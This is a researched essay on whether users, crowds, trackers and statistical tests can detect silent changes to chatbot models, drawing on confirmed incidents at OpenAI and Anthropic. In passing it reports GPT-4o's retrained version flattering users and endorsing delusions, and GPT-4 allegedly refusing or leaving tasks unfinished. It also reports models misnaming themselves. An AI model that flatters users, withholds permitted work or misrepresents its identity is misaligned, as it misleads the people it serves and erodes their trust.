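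In late 2023, users again complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, this time because it refused requests or left work unfinished. OpenAI responded that it had not updated the model since November, according to *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024). Some users then proposed that the model had learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off big projects until the new year. The model might be imitating them, since a system prompt can include the current date.

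If this were true, users would have been right that the answers had changed but wrong to think that OpenAI had changed the model.

Rob Lynch, an amateur researcher, tested whether the date affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. He gave it the same coding task many times through the API and set the date in the system prompt to May in some runs and December in others. The December answers were shorter, and the difference was statistically significant.

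Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, objected that Lynch's test assumed a normal distribution, which the answer lengths did not follow. With a more suitable test, he found no significant difference, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* He also considered the gap too small for users to notice, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*. However, TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* mentions that others had reproduced Lynch's result.

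The theory therefore remains unproven. Even if the date does affect the length of answers, Lynch did not test whether it affects refusals, which users were also complaining about. The episode is also not a clear example of a false belief, because in February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 should now be much less lazy, which suggests the company had found something to fix.

### What other users say

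Social media can make bad luck look like a change in the model. If one in a hundred of the 70,000 unlucky users in the earlier example complains online, 700 complaints will appear in a week when the model hasn't changed. The roughly 350,000 users who had no failures that week have little reason to post. A user who searches for an explanation of their own bad week will find hundreds of people saying the model has got worse.

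A secret downgrade is also easier to believe in if the company would profit from one. During the 2023 complaints about laziness, Semafor pointed out that a lazier chatbot would save OpenAI money.

There is some experimental evidence that other people's opinions affect how users judge software. Kosch and colleagues describe a study in which players saw positive, neutral or negative ratings of a video game before trying it. Good ratings led players to rate the game higher if it lived up to them, but to judge it more harshly if it disappointed. Complaints about a chatbot might spread in a similar way, but this study doesn't show that they do.

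The largest body of evidence on what users say about AI models comes from *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026). The study used a language model to classify the tone and topics of 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025, then compared posts from before and after 35 model releases.

The share of negative posts about OpenAI's models was 10.3 percentage points higher in the 46 days after GPT-5's release than in the 46 days before. Posts about declining performance rose by 9.3 points, and a category that included unexpected downgrades rose by 7.4 points. These posts were not false alarms, because the model had really changed. But the announcement of the change may have led some people to blame the new model for failures they would otherwise have put down to chance.

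News of a release does not always make people more critical. After Claude 4 came out, the share of negative posts about Anthropic's models fell by 10.5 percentage points, and complaints about inconsistent behaviour also became less common. If simply knowing about a new model made people see faults, these complaints should have increased.

The reaction to Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, shows that some users suspect a decline before they have had time to observe one. One user advised others to save screenshots right away so they would have proof when Anthropic quietly made the model worse in a few weeks. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this suspicion "pre-formed even at release time". Posts about declining performance rose by 6.8 points after the release. But some of these complaints were justified, because Anthropic acknowledged a fault that affected Opus 4.1 from 28 to 31 August.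 New weekly usage limits, which took effect about three weeks after the release, also angered users and may have made them less forgiving of ordinary mistakes.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues did not test whether the models had changed. They also warn that the posts are not independent, because the same people post repeatedly and discussion comes in bursts. A burst of complaints could mean that users are influencing one another, or that many have noticed the same fault separately. Telling these apart requires a record of what the company changed and when.

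## Have public complaints about silent changes been right?

Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several episodes in which users complained that a model had changed. The companies described what they had altered and when, so we can check the complaints. In most of these episodes, users had noticed a real difference, although many blamed the wrong cause. But companies rarely publish anything about unfounded complaints, so these episodes can't show how often complaints are right.

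### April 2025: GPT-4o starts flattering people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a retrained version. It expected the difference to be subtle and did not announce the update in advance. Users soon complained that ChatGPT had become too flattering and even supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

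The users were right, and in this case the weights had changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, the new signal probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In less than a week, a user could have talked to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a revised system prompt, and the old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o.

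OpenAI's tests before the launch had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' ratings, a decision it later called wrong. None of its launch tests measured flattery. The ratings may not have revealed the problem because flattering answers are pleasant, and people may object only after seeing many of them.

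### August and September 2025: three bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It found three separate bugs, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

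The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8%, went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google were much less affected. On Amazon's service, the error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

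The routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server was likely to stay there. Suppose, for example, that 0.8% of messages go wrong and each user sends 100, in five conversations of 20. If every message were routed independently, 55% of users would get at least one bad answer, and most of those would get only one or two. If whole conversations went to one server or the other, only 4% of users would be affected, but they would typically get 20 bad answers in a row. Users would then disagree about whether Claude had got worse, with both the affected few and nearly everyone else certain they were right.

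A second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. This put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or obvious errors in code. The bug affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic removed it on 2 September. Thai script in an English answer is strong evidence of a fault, but not of a different model.

The remaining bug was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens. Under some conditions the shortcut returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the change on 4 September. It undid the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so a user who repeated a question to check a suspicion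 might well have got a good answer.

Anthropic said all three were faults in the systems around the models and did not involve new weights. The company also denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify that denial, but the documented faults are enough to explain many of the complaints without deliberate throttling.

Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change it had made that day.

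### September 2025: ChatGPT sends some messages to another model

In late September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers accused OpenAI of secretly switching them to inferior models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. They had evidence beyond their own impressions. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* reports that the switching was discovered on 27 September, when a user posted technical data showing that some conversations went to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety.

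Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. OpenAI had begun testing a system that could switch from the chosen model to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics. The system worked message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that if the user didn't ask, the model could change mid-conversation without them noticing.

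OpenAI had described this kind of routing in a blog post earlier that month, but only for moments of "acute distress". The Decoder noted that Turley's statement covered any sensitive or emotional conversation.

Users were therefore right that a different model, with different weights, was answering some messages, but they and OpenAI still disagreed about the reason. In the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), one user insisted that OpenAI was rerouting prompts purely to save resources and mentioned screenshots of rerouted messages that were not sensitive. Such screenshots would show that the router rerouted ordinary messages but not why, since a safety filter that makes mistakes would do the same.

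### February 2026: an older model answers for GPT-5.3-Codex

On 12 February 2026, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, described a similar experience on the programmers' forum Hacker News (*Ask HN*, 2026). The user said they had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning when, in the afternoon, it became much slower and felt very different. They then switched on Codex's logs, which showed that the answering model was GPT-5.2.

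A week earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) had announced new safeguards against misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex for hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms that automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such work. The company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that the monitors would sometimes flag legitimate work. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool notified users when they were switched, so most of the people affected were not told.

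This is the clearest documented case of a user sensing a model substitution and then confirming it. But the user was partly lucky that the cue was right. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user had found the genuine GPT-5.3-Codex about three times slower than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, so a sudden slowdown could mean either that the model had changed or that the servers were busy.

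The Hacker News user later wrote that the rerouting had returned and was now easy to notice. That is plausible, because the logs provide the kind of immediate feedback that helped Czech readers learn to spot AI-generated text. But the user mentions only successes, not how often they suspected rerouting and the logs showed none.

### March and April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic began investigating the reports early that month and published its findings in late April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It found three causes, none of which involved the model's weights.

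On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because on high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort made the model only slightly less capable and much faster. A message in the program explained the change, so it was not strictly silent. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices telling them how to change the setting, but most users left it at medium, and the company restored the higher default on 7 April.

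Anthropic then introduced a bug on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. To save money and time, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the program deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. The bug also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

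How much a person noticed depended on their working habits. Willison (2026) had 11 old sessions open when the report came out, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Someone who finished each task in one sitting would never have triggered the bug.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and the text between its actions to 25. The change had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran broader tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure their effects, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Claude Opus 4.7 had come out on the same day as the instruction, so users who switched immediately could have attributed worse answers to the new model, but the instruction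 also made the older Opus 4.6 worse.

Neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. Many employees were using a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from them. Anthropic said that users who sent in reports or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find the causes.

Anthropic's API was unaffected throughout, so a developer who tested the models there every day would have seen no decline and might have wrongly concluded that the Claude Code users were imagining one.

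### July 2026: an unresolved complaint

On 12 July 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone, Thibault Sottiaux of its Codex team announced changes to make the model "more efficient across the board" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that the efficiency gains were expected to make subscribers' allowances last about 10% longer (*OpenAI优化GPT-5.6 Sol并放宽使用限额*, 2026).

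Some subscribers found the opposite. In the forum thread *Confused about Codex limit usage after GPT-5.6 release (Plus plan)*, one wrote that tasks that had used 4% to 5% of a five-hour allowance with GPT-5.5 now used 9% to 12%. Another, who used GPT-5.6 Sol, wondered whether OpenAI had changed the reasoning budget, the reuse of processed text or how it counted usage. Nobody in the thread confirmed or ruled out any of these.

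These users had a meter reading, which is better evidence than a feeling that answers have got worse. But every cause they suggested would change the reading in the same way, and so would harder tasks. An efficiency improvement can also leave a model's answers unchanged, so the July announcement doesn't show whether the model had started to reason less.

### Right about the difference, often wrong about the cause

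Apart from the July complaints, these episodes involved nine changes. The table compares how long each lasted and whether it affected the weights.

| Change | Weights behind the answers | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Retrained | About 5 days |
| Claude routing error | Same | 30 days until the first fix |
| Claude text corruption | Same | 8 days |
| Claude token-selection bug | Same | 9 days for Haiku 3.5, 17 for Opus 3 |
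| ChatGPT safety routing | Another model's, for some messages | OpenAI defended it as a safeguard |
| GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting | Another model's, for flagged users | OpenAI defended it as a safeguard |
| Claude Code default effort | Same | 34 days |
| Claude Code reasoning bug | Same | 15 days |
| Claude Code length limit | Same | 4 days |

Six of the nine changes did not alter the model's weights. In those cases, users who complained that "the model" had got worse were right that the product had got worse but wrong to blame the model. In the two routing cases, a different model was answering, and users knew this because they had found its name in technical data. No published case shows ordinary users correctly naming a substitute model from its answers alone.

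Users could tell little about the cause of a change from the text in a chat window. They also had no way to know about a load balancing change or a compiler bug, but they had heard of companies switching to cheaper models.

Company tests did no better at first. Benchmarks tend to consist of self-contained tasks, so they would miss a bug that appears only after an hour's break. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests barely changes an average score. Tests also cover only the problems somebody thought to include, and in April 2025 those did not include flattery. Users try far more kinds of tasks, in far more settings, than any test does.

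### The complaints nobody counts

All of this evidence comes from incidents that a company confirmed, so it can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate.

Most complaints are never confirmed or refuted. In the forum post *Three possible bugs*, for example, a subscriber suspected that requests for OpenAI's Pro model went to a much smaller one, but could not determine which model was answering GPT-5.6 Sol requests. If the suspicion was wrong, probably no one will publish a report about it.

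OpenAI published one investigation that largely did not support its users' complaints. In the weeks after it launched the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025, more and more people reported that Codex was performing worse. The company assigned a team of engineers to investigate full time for a week and made all employees use the same setup as customers. Tibo Sottiaux, who led the team, reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) that it had found no large problem that would explain a steady decline.

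The team tested every version of the command-line tool from 0.40 onward, along with two months of changes to the system prompt, and found no regression. Users had also complained that tasks took longer, but measured response times had improved. Some of them had probably noticed that the model kept retrying slow tasks and allowing more time for each attempt.

The smaller faults included some older hardware that performed slightly worse than the rest, which OpenAI removed. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

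People had also changed how they used Codex: they were connecting it to more outside tools, and a growing share of sessions ran long enough for the program to replace the conversation with a summary. Tests confirmed that the model did worse the more often this happened in a session. Users in these sessions were right that they were getting worse results, even though no one had downgraded the model. This is better evidence than Welinder and Willison had in 2023 that changes in use can look like changes in a model. However, OpenAI was investigating its own product, and nobody outside the company has repeated the analysis.

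Other checks have also produced evidence against the complaints. In 2024, for example, Aider reported stable coding scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But two or three published checks are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

Even during a confirmed incident, some of the people who complain are wrong about their own experience. About 30% of Claude Code users were exposed to the routing error in August 2025. Suppose that 15% of those users complained, along with 5% of the rest, who had just happened to get bad responses. Then 44% of the complaints would have come from people the error hadn't affected. One of the other two bugs may have affected some of them, but Anthropic's report would have seemed to confirm all of the complaints.

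Changes that users fail to notice also go uncounted. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that some of its servers occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Its account mentions no complaints from users. Companies presumably make many other small changes that nobody outside notices, so no list of incidents includes them.

### What a crowd can detect

Complaints can still be informative in large numbers, even if each one is nearly worthless. Suppose people have 100,000 sessions a day with a chatbot and normally complain about 1% of them, which makes 1,000 complaints on an average day. If the sessions are independent, the standard deviation of the daily total is

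$$\sqrt{np(1-p)} = \sqrt{100{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 31.5$$

A silent change that raises the complaint rate to 1.2% adds 200 complaints a day. That is 6.4 standard deviations, far more than chance would produce.

No individual user could notice this change. If each complaint counts as a report that the model has changed, the hit rate is 1.2% and the false alarm rate is 1%, which gives a d′ of about 0.07. One person with ten sessions a day would need 27 years to collect as much evidence as the crowd does in a day.

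The calculation depends on people complaining independently, and they don't. One popular post can prompt hundreds of others to complain, and a bad news story about the company can put everyone in a worse mood on the same day. If *ρ* is the average correlation between any two sessions, the standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

With a correlation of only 0.0001 between users, the standard deviation of daily complaints rises from 31.5 to about 104, so 200 extra complaints are only 1.9 standard deviations above normal. That would happen about once a month without any change in the model. More users would barely help, because the swings caused by shared mood grow with the number of users. However large *n* becomes, the same rise in the complaint rate can never exceed about two standard deviations.

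A crowd also has trouble detecting faults that affect few sessions. Suppose people complain about 10% of the sessions that a fault spoils. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A fault that spoiled the same share of sessions would add 72 complaints a day, which is 2.3 standard deviations if complaints are independent and 0.7 if they are linked as above. At the error's peak of 16%, there would be 1,440 extra complaints a day, or about 14 standard deviations even with the links. These complaint rates are invented, but they help explain why Anthropic could not tell the early August reports from ordinary variation and why the increase was obvious by the end of the month.

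Complaints don't help detect a change that people like. The small group that tried the flattering version of GPT-4o gave it good ratings, so counting thumbs-down clicks might not have revealed a problem.

The provider can avoid some of the correlation between complaints by comparing users on the same day. Suppose half of the 100,000 sessions run on altered servers and draw 600 complaints, while the other half draw 500. The gap is three standard deviations, and a news story can't easily explain it because it would affect both halves about equally. OpenAI's Codex team prepared for comparisons like this in October 2025, when it began linking each piece of feedback to the hardware that had produced the answer. Tibo explained that the team wanted enough feedback to flag anomalies on any group of machines.

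Only the provider knows how many sessions there were, how many led to complaints and which servers handled them. People outside the company see only the complaints that users choose to post. If these double in a week, an outsider cannot tell whether the model has got worse, the number of users has doubled, or one angry post has spread.

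## What can a user check without special tools?

A user with only a chat window can ask the model its name, read the label on the screen, look for changes in how it writes, or repeat old tasks and compare the results. The first three checks are quick but miss many changes. Repeating old tasks can reveal a change, but it takes hundreds of prompts.

### Asking the model its name

In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each through their APIs. Only 8% of the answers named the exact model. Another 56% were correct but incomplete, and most of these gave only the company or the model family. The other 36% were wrong, usually because they named another company's model. Consistent answers were no sign of accuracy; for example, Claude Sonnet 5 identified itself as GPT-5 all ten times.

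Models get their names wrong because they can't look up which weights are running. They produce a likely answer based on their training text, which contains a lot of text by and about other chatbots. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. A user who asked in three separate chats would have about a 95% chance of getting that answer at least once, even though the model really was DeepSeek.

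A wrong name doesn't prove that one model is a copy of another, either. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 27 models were confused about their identity, but their answers were distinct enough to rule out copying. A developer may still have trained a model on another model's answers, which Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, suspect is a common cause of wrong names. They asked 16 models about themselves using stories, pictures and other indirect questions. Depending on the model, 0% to 82% of conversations included a direct claim to a wrong identity. The rate was 61% for Kimi K2.5 but 11% for its successor, Kimi K2.6, so even an ordinary upgrade can change the name a model gives.

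When a model in a chat app names itself correctly, the name often comes from the system prompt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that the web versions of all the models it studied appeared to have system prompts that identified them. Through the API, without a system prompt, supposedly the same GPT-4o model often gave confused answers about its identity, particularly when asked which version of Claude it was.

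A model name that comes from the system prompt is only as reliable as the company that wrote the prompt. OpenAI said in September 2025 that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, which is useful if the company keeps that information accurate. A dishonest relay can put a false name in the prompt. When Tian added the kind of system prompt a relay might use, every substitute gave the name of the model it had replaced.

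### Reading the label on the screen

Anthropic, for example, tells users when it switches them from Claude Fable 5 or one of its successors to another model. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, automated checks run on every request and can send questions about hacking, much of biology and some kinds of AI development to a less capable Opus model. The app shows the notice and label described earlier and keeps the model menu on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back.

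The user may not have typed anything that explains the switch, because the checks also cover memories, files and search results. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation. On the API, switching is automatic only if the developer sets it up. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar system for a narrower set of requests to Opus 5 and 5.5.

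A label can be accurate and still leave out something important. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with a limit on AI research that weakened some answers and was hidden from users. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fable 5 still wrote these answers, so a label naming it would have been correct. Anthropic soon apologised and made its safeguards visible, but WinBuzzer (2026) noted that visible safeguards may be easier to probe, so a company can have a safety reason for not telling users.

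Some disclosures are much vaguer. A Hacker News commenter quoted Google's answer, in a September 2024 FAQ, to a question about which model Gemini was using: "We use various models at hand for specific tasks".

Even an accurate model name on every answer would have revealed only two of the nine confirmed changes in the previous section's table, the rerouting in ChatGPT and in Codex. Six of the other changes left the weights the same, and in the seventh, OpenAI retrained the model but kept the name GPT-4o.

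### Speed, length, knowledge and favourite words

A change in speed may reflect a new model or a different reasoning effort, but it may also reflect how busy the servers are, as with GPT-5.3-Codex. One Hacker News user found Claude about three times faster than usual just after an hour-long outage, and thought this was because many people had given up. A change in speed is better evidence if it lasts for days and remains when speeds are compared at the same time of day.

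The length of answers can change because of the model, the system prompt or the question, and the effects of two such changes can cancel out. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor, and Anthropic added the length limit to Claude Code partly to counteract this. Someone who switched to the new model that day got both changes and might have noticed no difference in length.

A user can test a model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which its training data ends, by asking about recent events. If the model could describe an event last month but can't now, with web search turned off both times, an older model may be answering. But the earlier answer may have come from a stored memory or the system prompt, and models often know little about the last few months before their cutoff. The check also can't detect a quantized copy or a lower reasoning effort, because neither changes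 the training data.

Different models often share favourite words. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories. In 28 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of all answers. *Forty Questions* (2026) shows that many such answers combined can identify a model, but they must be compared with stored profiles of the candidate models, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

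A model's habits also depend on the conversation. When Tian asked one of Google's Gemma models for a random digit, it answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. Familiar phrases can persist even after the model changes. When Tian switched models partway through a conversation, the new model picked up the style of the earlier answers.

### A home test

A better check is to give the product the same prompts before and after the suspected change. The prompts should have answers that are clearly right or wrong. The user needs to save the prompts and the first set of answers before suspecting anything, because otherwise they can only compare the new answers with their memory of the old ones.

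Choosing prompts because the model once got them right can make an unchanged model look worse later. If the model succeeds on these prompts 90% of the time, running 100 of them again will produce about ten failures. The user can avoid this by choosing the prompts first, then running them again and using the second set of answers as the baseline.

Users should enter each prompt in a new conversation, with memory, custom instructions and web search turned off and the same model and reasoning effort selected. New conversations prevent earlier messages from influencing the answer. They also help with faults like Anthropic's "sticky" routing error, which could have sent every one of 20 prompts in a conversation to the same faulty server.

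Repeating a test on different days and at different hours makes it less likely that one busy afternoon will skew the result. A Hacker News user who got worse answers every afternoon suspected that American demand was the cause, but admitted that it might have been their own tiredness by that time of day.

Tiredness and expectation can also affect how people grade answers. In the same discussion, a developer described announcing improvements to an AI product before they had gone live. Users immediately praised the return of the "missing" performance. To reduce this bias, a user can put the old and new answers into one file without dates, have someone else shuffle them, and grade them before looking up which is which.

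The remaining question is how many answers to collect. Suppose the model used to get a proportion *p*₁ of answers right and now gets *p*₂ right. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and only a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, the number needed on each side is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% hit rate. For a fall from 90% to 80%, this gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 answers before the change and 200 after it. The number of answers needed depends heavily on the size of the fall.

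| Fall in correct answers | Answers needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | About 30 |
| 90% to 70% | About 60 |
| 90% to 80% | About 200 |
| 90% to 85% | About 680 |
| 90% to 87.5% | About 2,500 |

The last row is what a user would face if a provider sent a quarter of requests to a model that scored 80%.

With 200 answers from before the suspected change and 200 from after, a drop in the score from 90% to 80% is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. This gives the test a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.8, far above the near-zero sensitivity of the people in the face-recognition experiment. With only 20 answers from each period, the test would detect the same drop about one time in seven.

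Instead of 200 different prompts, the user can run 40 prompts five times each, although the result then applies only to those 40 tasks. At two minutes per answer, the test would still take about 13 hours. A positive result would show only that something in the product had changed.

Claude Code users have a baseline even if they never planned one, because the program stores a transcript of every session on their computers. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 Stella Laurenzo, AMD's AI director, analysed 6,852 of these files, containing 234,760 actions by the model, to find out when its behaviour had changed. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, first pointed to the lower default reasoning effort, but Laurenzo's team had been using the maximum setting. He later acknowledged that a feature introduced in February, which let the model decide how long to think, sometimes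 allotted no reasoning.

Users can misread logs too. On 5 March, Anthropic began leaving the model's reasoning out of local transcripts by default. This would make it look as if the model had stopped reasoning, even if it was reasoning as much as before. The kinds of tasks logged can also change from month to month, a problem that a fixed set of prompts avoids.

### Public trackers

Some websites run fixed tests for everyone. MarginLab runs 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a coding benchmark, through Claude Code every day, so it can detect changes to the program as well as to the model. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a day's score has to move by about 13.8 percentage points to count as statistically significant. The threshold is 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points for four weeks' 1,400 tasks.

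A modest decline is therefore hard to detect from daily scores. If the model got four points worse, its score would drop below the daily threshold on about 8% of days, compared with 2.5% if nothing had changed. A co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day instead. But the tracker's maker put the API cost of the daily runs at $100 to $150 on Hacker News. If that covers 50 tasks, five runs of 300 would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day.

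In January 2026, the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. *The Claude Code Nerf* mentions that Anthropic rolled back a change to the software around the model on 26 January. The tracker may have detected the effect of that change, but the article doesn't connect the two.

The tracker missed the following spring's changes. In early April, a Hacker News user pointed out that it still showed "Nominal". By then, Claude Code had been running with a lower default effort for a month. The bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning was also active, but benchmark tasks don't normally include the hour-long break that triggered it.

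The tracker also had little chance of detecting the length limit later that month, which lasted four days and lowered performance by 3% in one of Anthropic's tests. In four days the tracker would run 200 tasks, only enough to detect a fall of about seven points or more.

A second tracker, described in AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*, tests 25 models from six companies through their APIs. It runs coding tasks every four hours and tests of reasoning and tool use daily. To find slow declines, it adds up how far each day's median score $x_i$ falls below the running average $\bar{x}_i$, minus a small tolerance δ:

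$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (\bar{x}_i - x_i - \delta)$$

An alarm goes off when this total rises more than a threshold λ above its lowest point so far. Random changes mostly cancel out, while a lasting decline keeps adding to the total. For coding and reasoning, δ is 0.01 and λ is 0.30. If scores run from 0 to 1, as these values suggest, a lasting 10-point fall would set off the alarm after about four days. A three-point fall would take at least two weeks, so a change as small and short as Anthropic's length limit would go unnoticed.

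A lower threshold would catch smaller changes but cause more false alarms. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, warns that even small false alarm rates add up when detectors run continuously. AI Stupid Level has 75 of these detectors, three for each model. If each had a 5% false alarm rate per day, about four would go off by chance on an average day.

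The site also runs two short tests every hour to catch sudden collapses. When its developers inserted 22 artificial drops from 100 to 50 into past data, the hourly tests caught all of them, with a median delay of four hours. Few of the confirmed changes in the previous section were likely to have had an effect that large.

As of 8 November 2026, none of the 75 slow-decline detectors had gone off. This could mean that no model had declined, or that any declines were too small or brief to detect. The site would also have missed the Claude Code changes that spring, because they didn't affect the API. It has dated two new model builds to the minute, but from identifiers that the provider returned with each answer, not from the scores.

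## Can statistical tests show that a service's model has changed?

The home test and the public trackers score each answer only as right or wrong, which discards most of the information in it. Two models can get the same score while using quite different words. Statistical tests can detect smaller changes because they compare the words, or the probabilities the model assigns to them. Their sensitivity depends largely on what the service returns and whether the tester has a copy of the genuine model.

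### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets of answers could come from the same distribution. If only the developer can run the model, the tester can instead compare the service's current answers with ones saved earlier to check whether the service has changed since then.

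The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) then compares the average similarity *k* within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{\text{reference}} + \bar{k}_{\text{service}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{between}}$$

If the same model wrote both sets of answers, an answer is about as similar to those in the other set as to those in its own, and the result is close to zero.

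Suppose the prompt asks for a three-word description of a painting. The genuine model answers "calm blue sea", "calm blue lake" and "calm grey sea". The service answers "wild blue sea", "wild dark sea" and "wild dark lake". In both sets, two answers from the same set share 5/3 words on average, while two answers from different sets share 7/9. The MMD is therefore 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 7/9, or about 1.78.

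To find out whether 1.78 is large, the tester divides the six answers into two sets of three in every possible way. There are ten ways, and the nine other than the original all give an MMD of 0.67 or less. If the service ran the genuine model, the original division would have had a one in ten chance of giving the highest MMD, so the p-value is 0.1. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and no result with three answers in each set could reach that threshold. Four answers in each set allow 35 divisions and a p-value as low as 0.03. Real tests have too many divisions to list, so the software tries several hundred or a thousand at random.

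Gao and colleagues tried the test on quantized copies of five models and on copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that makes text traceable. They used 25 Wikipedia snippets as prompts and collected ten continuations of each. At a 5% false alarm rate, the median hit rate was 77.4%, or a d′ of about 2.4. The test also detected extra training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the training was on code and the test prompts were still from Wikipedia.

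Services often return plain text instead of tokens, so the tester must compare answers character by character, which weakens the test. For Llama 3.1 8B, the character-level test still detected a 4-bit copy every time, but detected an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely more than the false alarm rate. It always detected a switch to another company's model, and detected switches between the most similar models in Meta's Llama family about 75% of the time.

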